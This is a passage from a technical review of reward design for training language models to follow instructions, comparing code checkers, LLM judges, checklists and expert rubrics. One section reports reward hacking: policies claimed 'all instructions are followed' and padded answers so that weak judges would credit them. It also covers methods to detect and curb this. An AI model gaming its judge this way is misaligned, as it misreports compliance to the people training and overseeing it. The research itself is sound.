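A reward based only on program checks omits soft constraints, which make up about 78% of the constraints in the *VerIF* training set. To include them, developers have a language model judge each response against a checklist or rubric. The list can also cover the request itself, so a one-word answer like "config" would fail an item requiring the response to explain the code.

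### Code and a judge in one reward

Peng and colleagues took 25,000 examples from four public datasets and had a language model list constraints that each example's answer already met, such as constraints on style. A script added length limits based on the answer's length. Each combination of constraints should therefore be possible to satisfy, because the existing answer satisfies it. About 22,000 prompts had at least two constraints, and those prompts averaged 6.2 constraints each.

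During GRPO training, code returns h = 1 if a response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, reads all the soft constraints at once and returns s = 1 only if the response meets all of them. The reward is the average:

$$r = \frac{h+s}{2}$$

A friendly, clear answer that runs to 130 words gets 0.5, and so does an 80-word answer in the wrong tone.

The table shows results for Tülu 3 SFT, which had no preference training. Multi-IF tests conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraint types.

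| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |
| Code, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71% |
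| Code, with a specially trained 7B judge | 80.0% | 52.7% | 70% |

Training with only the code checker improved IFEval by six points but left the policy worse on CFBench than it was before training. Ignoring the hard constraints lowered the IFEval score by eight points but did not lower the CFBench score. Peng and colleagues conclude that removing either checker hurts, which is true of IFEval and Multi-IF but not of CFBench. Replacing the code checker with the judge lowered each test score by only two or three points, less than the judge's poor accuracy on length and keywords would suggest.

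Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did worse than QwQ-32B despite being more than twice as large. Peng and colleagues suggest that checking several soft constraints in one pass requires reasoning step by step, which QwQ-32B is trained to do.

With the combined reward, the policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality, rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu policy, trained with program checks alone, had lost 12 points. But the Tülu policy had already been through preference training, so it started with higher general quality that it could lose. A second *VerIF* policy, built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, improved from 59.9% to 75.6% on IFEval, while its AlpacaEval score slipped from 16.6 to 15.5.

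### Checklists compared with reward models

*VerIF* does not include a run with a scalar reward model on the same prompts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* does. In its Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct experiment, described earlier, DPO on a reward model's labels did not improve IFEval scores.

To write a checklist, the researchers had four small models answer the prompt to get responses of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no questions with importance weights. The same model graded each response on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such grades. If a program could check a requirement exactly, they averaged the program's score (0 or 100) with the model's. They used the weighted average over the checklist to choose the preferred response in each pair for DPO.

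| Source of the DPO labels | IFEval | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge with a checklist, plus code | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 36.2 |

The judge is much larger than either reward model, but its size probably doesn't explain the better results, because the same judge with nearly the same prompt and no checklist lowered every score (fourth row). Code accounts for only part of the gain, since checklists without code still reached 73.8 on FollowBench. The full method also raised FollowBench's score on content constraints by 6.4 points, whereas the Skywork labels lowered it.

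Checklist quality also matters. When the 72B model wrote checklists from the prompt alone, without seeing flawed answers, the policy trained on them scored 76.9 on IFEval and 72.8 on FollowBench. In a manual comparison on 50 prompts, these checklists were less comprehensive than those written after seeing flawed answers, and they more often combined several requirements in one question.

The Skywork reward model still produced a better chat policy than checklist scores did, by nearly nine points on AlpacaEval. On the first RewardBench, it also chose correctly in more of the difficult chat comparisons (89.9%, against 80.7% for checklist scores). A developer who used RewardBench to choose between the two would have picked the one whose policy was worse at following instructions.

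This comparison is the most direct evidence that policies learn constraints better from checklists than from a scalar reward model. But it covers one starting policy and two reward models from 2024, and the IFEval difference is small. It also uses DPO on a fixed set of responses, so the policy could not adapt to the judge's errors as it would under GRPO.

### Rubrics written by experts

Models write most of the checklists above, but people wrote the rubrics in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion. The paper's training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), uses two trained models, both built on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to extend expert work to more prompts.

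One model learned from several thousand expert rubrics to write rubrics for new prompts, and its F1 score against experts' criteria rose from 0.64 to 0.79. The other learned to judge, first by imitating annotators' explanations and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts, then by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, where the reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators'. Its F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723).

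A Maverick policy trained with these two models improved from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Its IFEval score stayed at 90%. o3-mini decides which responses pass AdvancedIF. If it makes the same mistakes as the training judge, part of the AdvancedIF gain could come from responses that exploit those mistakes.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics written entirely by experts at Surge AI, a data company. Each of its 1,000 training prompts has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19. Many criteria depend on understanding the task. Surge AI gives the example of a work schedule that must not assign pork preparation to anyone with a religious dietary restriction.

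The experts also tested each criterion on a judge before using it. An expert graded a response by hand and checked that the judge's verdict matched. The expert then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The expert reworded the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, and the judge's verdicts then matched the expert's.

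Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reasoning on about 900 of the prompts. The reward was the share of criteria met, as judged by GPT-5-mini. On the held-out prompts, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Scores also rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge.

They describe AdvancedIF as independently developed, with different rubric authors. But He and colleagues name Surge as the vendor for their prompts and rubrics, and Surge AI says it helped build the benchmark. MultiChallenge is therefore the better test of whether the skill carries over to other people's instructions. Its largest gain was in retaining instructions over a conversation, from 23.6% to 45.7%. In one case, a user asked for answers of no more than three sentences and, eight turns later, requested a full camera setup. The original model wrote five sentences in all four attempts,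 and the trained one wrote three each time.

Compliance with system-prompt rules improved in all three projects that used reinforcement learning. *VerIF* raised Tülu 3 SFT's score on SysBench, a test of system-prompt instructions, from 33.2% to 54.7%, although the training data contained only single-turn requests. On AdvancedIF's system-prompt category, RIFL gained 9 points and ComplexConstraints gained 12. These gains are encouraging for the bread assistant's rule about French, given how poorly scalar reward models ranked responses to system-prompt instructions.

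Neither RIFL nor ComplexConstraints includes a run with a scalar reward model, and Mehta and colleagues did only one training run. Goldstein and colleagues point out that neither project has released its training data, so outsiders can't easily add the scalar reward model control.

### All-or-nothing or partial credit

RIFL rewards a response only if it meets every criterion, whereas ComplexConstraints gives credit for each one. Suppose the bread assistant's checklist has five items: at most 80 words, three bullet points, an explanation of the gluten, a friendly tone and language a beginner can follow. The policy writes three answers:

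- Answer A meets all five requirements.
- Answer B is friendly, clear and complete, with three bullets, but runs to 130 words.
- Answer C has 75 words and three bullets, but it is a dry technical note on yeast that never mentions gluten.

| Answer | Items met | All-or-nothing reward | Averaged reward | *VerIF* reward | GRPO advantage, all-or-nothing | GRPO advantage, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
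| A | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | +1.41 | +1.07 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.71 | +0.27 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.71 | −1.34 |

Averaging ranks B above C, while the all-or-nothing reward ties them. More importantly, averaging gives B, the 130-word answer, a positive advantage because it beats the group's mean, so the update makes it more likely, whereas the all-or-nothing reward gives it a negative advantage and makes it less likely. If the policy had written only B and C, the all-or-nothing reward would have given no signal, but averaging would still have favored B.

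He and colleagues compared three rewards in what they call a preliminary experiment. The scores are the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

| Reward | Complex single-turn requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
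| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The paper reports an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, but that reward's scores in the three categories average 52.8. The all-or-nothing reward did best overall, which is partly expected because AdvancedIF scores responses the same way. The result for partial credit is harder to interpret. It lowered the score on single-turn requests by 11 points but beat all-or-nothing by eight points on instructions from earlier turns. If partial credit had simply taught the policy to meet most requirements instead of all of them, scores in both categories should have fallen.

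An all-or-nothing reward would probably have failed on ComplexConstraints. Qwen3-4B initially met 57.9% of the criteria. If it met each of 19 criteria independently with that probability, about one response in 30,000 would meet them all. The true rate is higher because failures tend to cluster, but most groups of responses would still contain none that met every criterion. Maverick, by contrast, fully passed about half of the AdvancedIF prompts before training. In a separate run on agent tasks, Surge AI found that switching from pass-or-fail to partial credit raised the share of tasks that gave any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

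Judge errors also matter more on long lists when every item has to pass. At the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a perfect response would have only a 38% chance of passing a 19-item list. All-or-nothing scoring therefore suits short lists that the policy sometimes completes, while long rubrics need partial credit.

Partial credit has its own problem on long lists, because breaking an 80-word limit costs only one nineteenth of the reward. Mehta and colleagues describe a more general reward that could treat such a limit separately:

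$$r = \text{share of required items met} + \alpha \cdot \text{share of bonus items met} - \beta \cdot \text{share of penalty items violated}$$

If the printed label's word limit were the only penalty item and β were set to 1, exceeding the limit would cancel the credit for everything else. The experiment did not test this, because every item was required and both weights were zero.

### When the policy learns to satisfy the judge

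A policy can raise its reward by persuading the judge instead of meeting the requirements. In early RIFL runs, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. When asked for a party invitation with five exclamation marks, a policy trained with the original Maverick as judge wrote the invitation, appended a tally of its exclamation marks, and then repeatedly rewrote the whole text. The policies in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* sometimes produced an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

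*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score J as the true quality plus a bias B and random noise ε:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

If the judge favors long answers or answers that claim to comply, training can raise B without improving true quality. This may have happened in *VerIF* when QwQ-32B checked all the constraints. The reward grew faster than with the other checkers, but the policy was worse than the one trained with both code and a judge.

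Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models from different companies check the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three models rejected.

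| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training was therefore not real. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

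The judges failed in three ways, each accounting for roughly a third of cases. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, assumed a claim that the answer never stated, or accepted something related to what the criterion asked for in place of the thing itself. For instance, a criterion might require the bread answer to say that resting relaxes the gluten and lets the flour absorb water, and the judge might accept an answer that mentions only one of these effects. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many errors, split among the three types in nearly the same proportions.

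A better judge does not help if the rubric omits something important. When a policy was trained with a stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred its answers, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to criteria that reward the presence of a point, which longer answers meet more easily. Requirements such as a word limit favor shorter answers, so the effect may be weaker for a checklist of constraints.

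He et al. tried to fix this problem by adding two criteria to every rubric: the response must be free of artifacts such as self-evaluation, and its last sentence must be complete. They report that these criteria fully resolved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is mainly example outputs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* similarly added a requirement that the response address the request directly, without off-topic material, and gave it the maximum weight.

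Training the judge helps too, but doesn't make it reliable on hard constraints. He and colleagues present an invitation from a policy trained with their fine-tuned judge as the better result, but it has ten exclamation marks instead of five, an error that a one-line program would have caught.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at every training step and scoring all responses to a prompt on what remains. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a template, such as a tidy bulleted summary that always earns credit for good organization. With equal weights, the average reward over many random subsets equals the full-rubric reward, so any benefit must come from how dropout changes individual updates. Dropout would do little against a trick that works on every criterion, such as claiming full compliance.

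Developers can also stop training before exploitation takes over. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in its system prompt, then compare how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric. In all four runs, Δ closely followed the reward from the three reference models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it did not reveal the fall in the reference models' reward.

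### The cost of judging

Judging can take far more computation than training. Grading the response pairs for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while DPO training took about three. Using five grades per question instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but gave less consistent results on FollowBench. A scalar reward model needs only one pass per response, though none of these studies directly compares how much computation the two methods use.

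In *VerIF*, the judge, QwQ-32B, ran on eight H800 GPUs and took about 180 seconds to score each batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgments. The smaller judge took 120 seconds on one GPU, about a twelfth of the computing time. The policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% for the policy trained with QwQ-32B. Mahmoud and colleagues give the expense of strong judges as one reason developers still use weak ones.

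Expert rubrics also require human labor, which is harder to reduce. For each ComplexConstraints prompt, one expert wrote the task and a reference answer, a second expert reviewed the rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Mehta and colleagues argue that this effort is worthwhile, citing a benchmark on which judges were about 27 points more accurate with human rubrics than with model-written ones. Their own experiment doesn't test this, because they did not train a policy on model-written rubrics for the same prompts.
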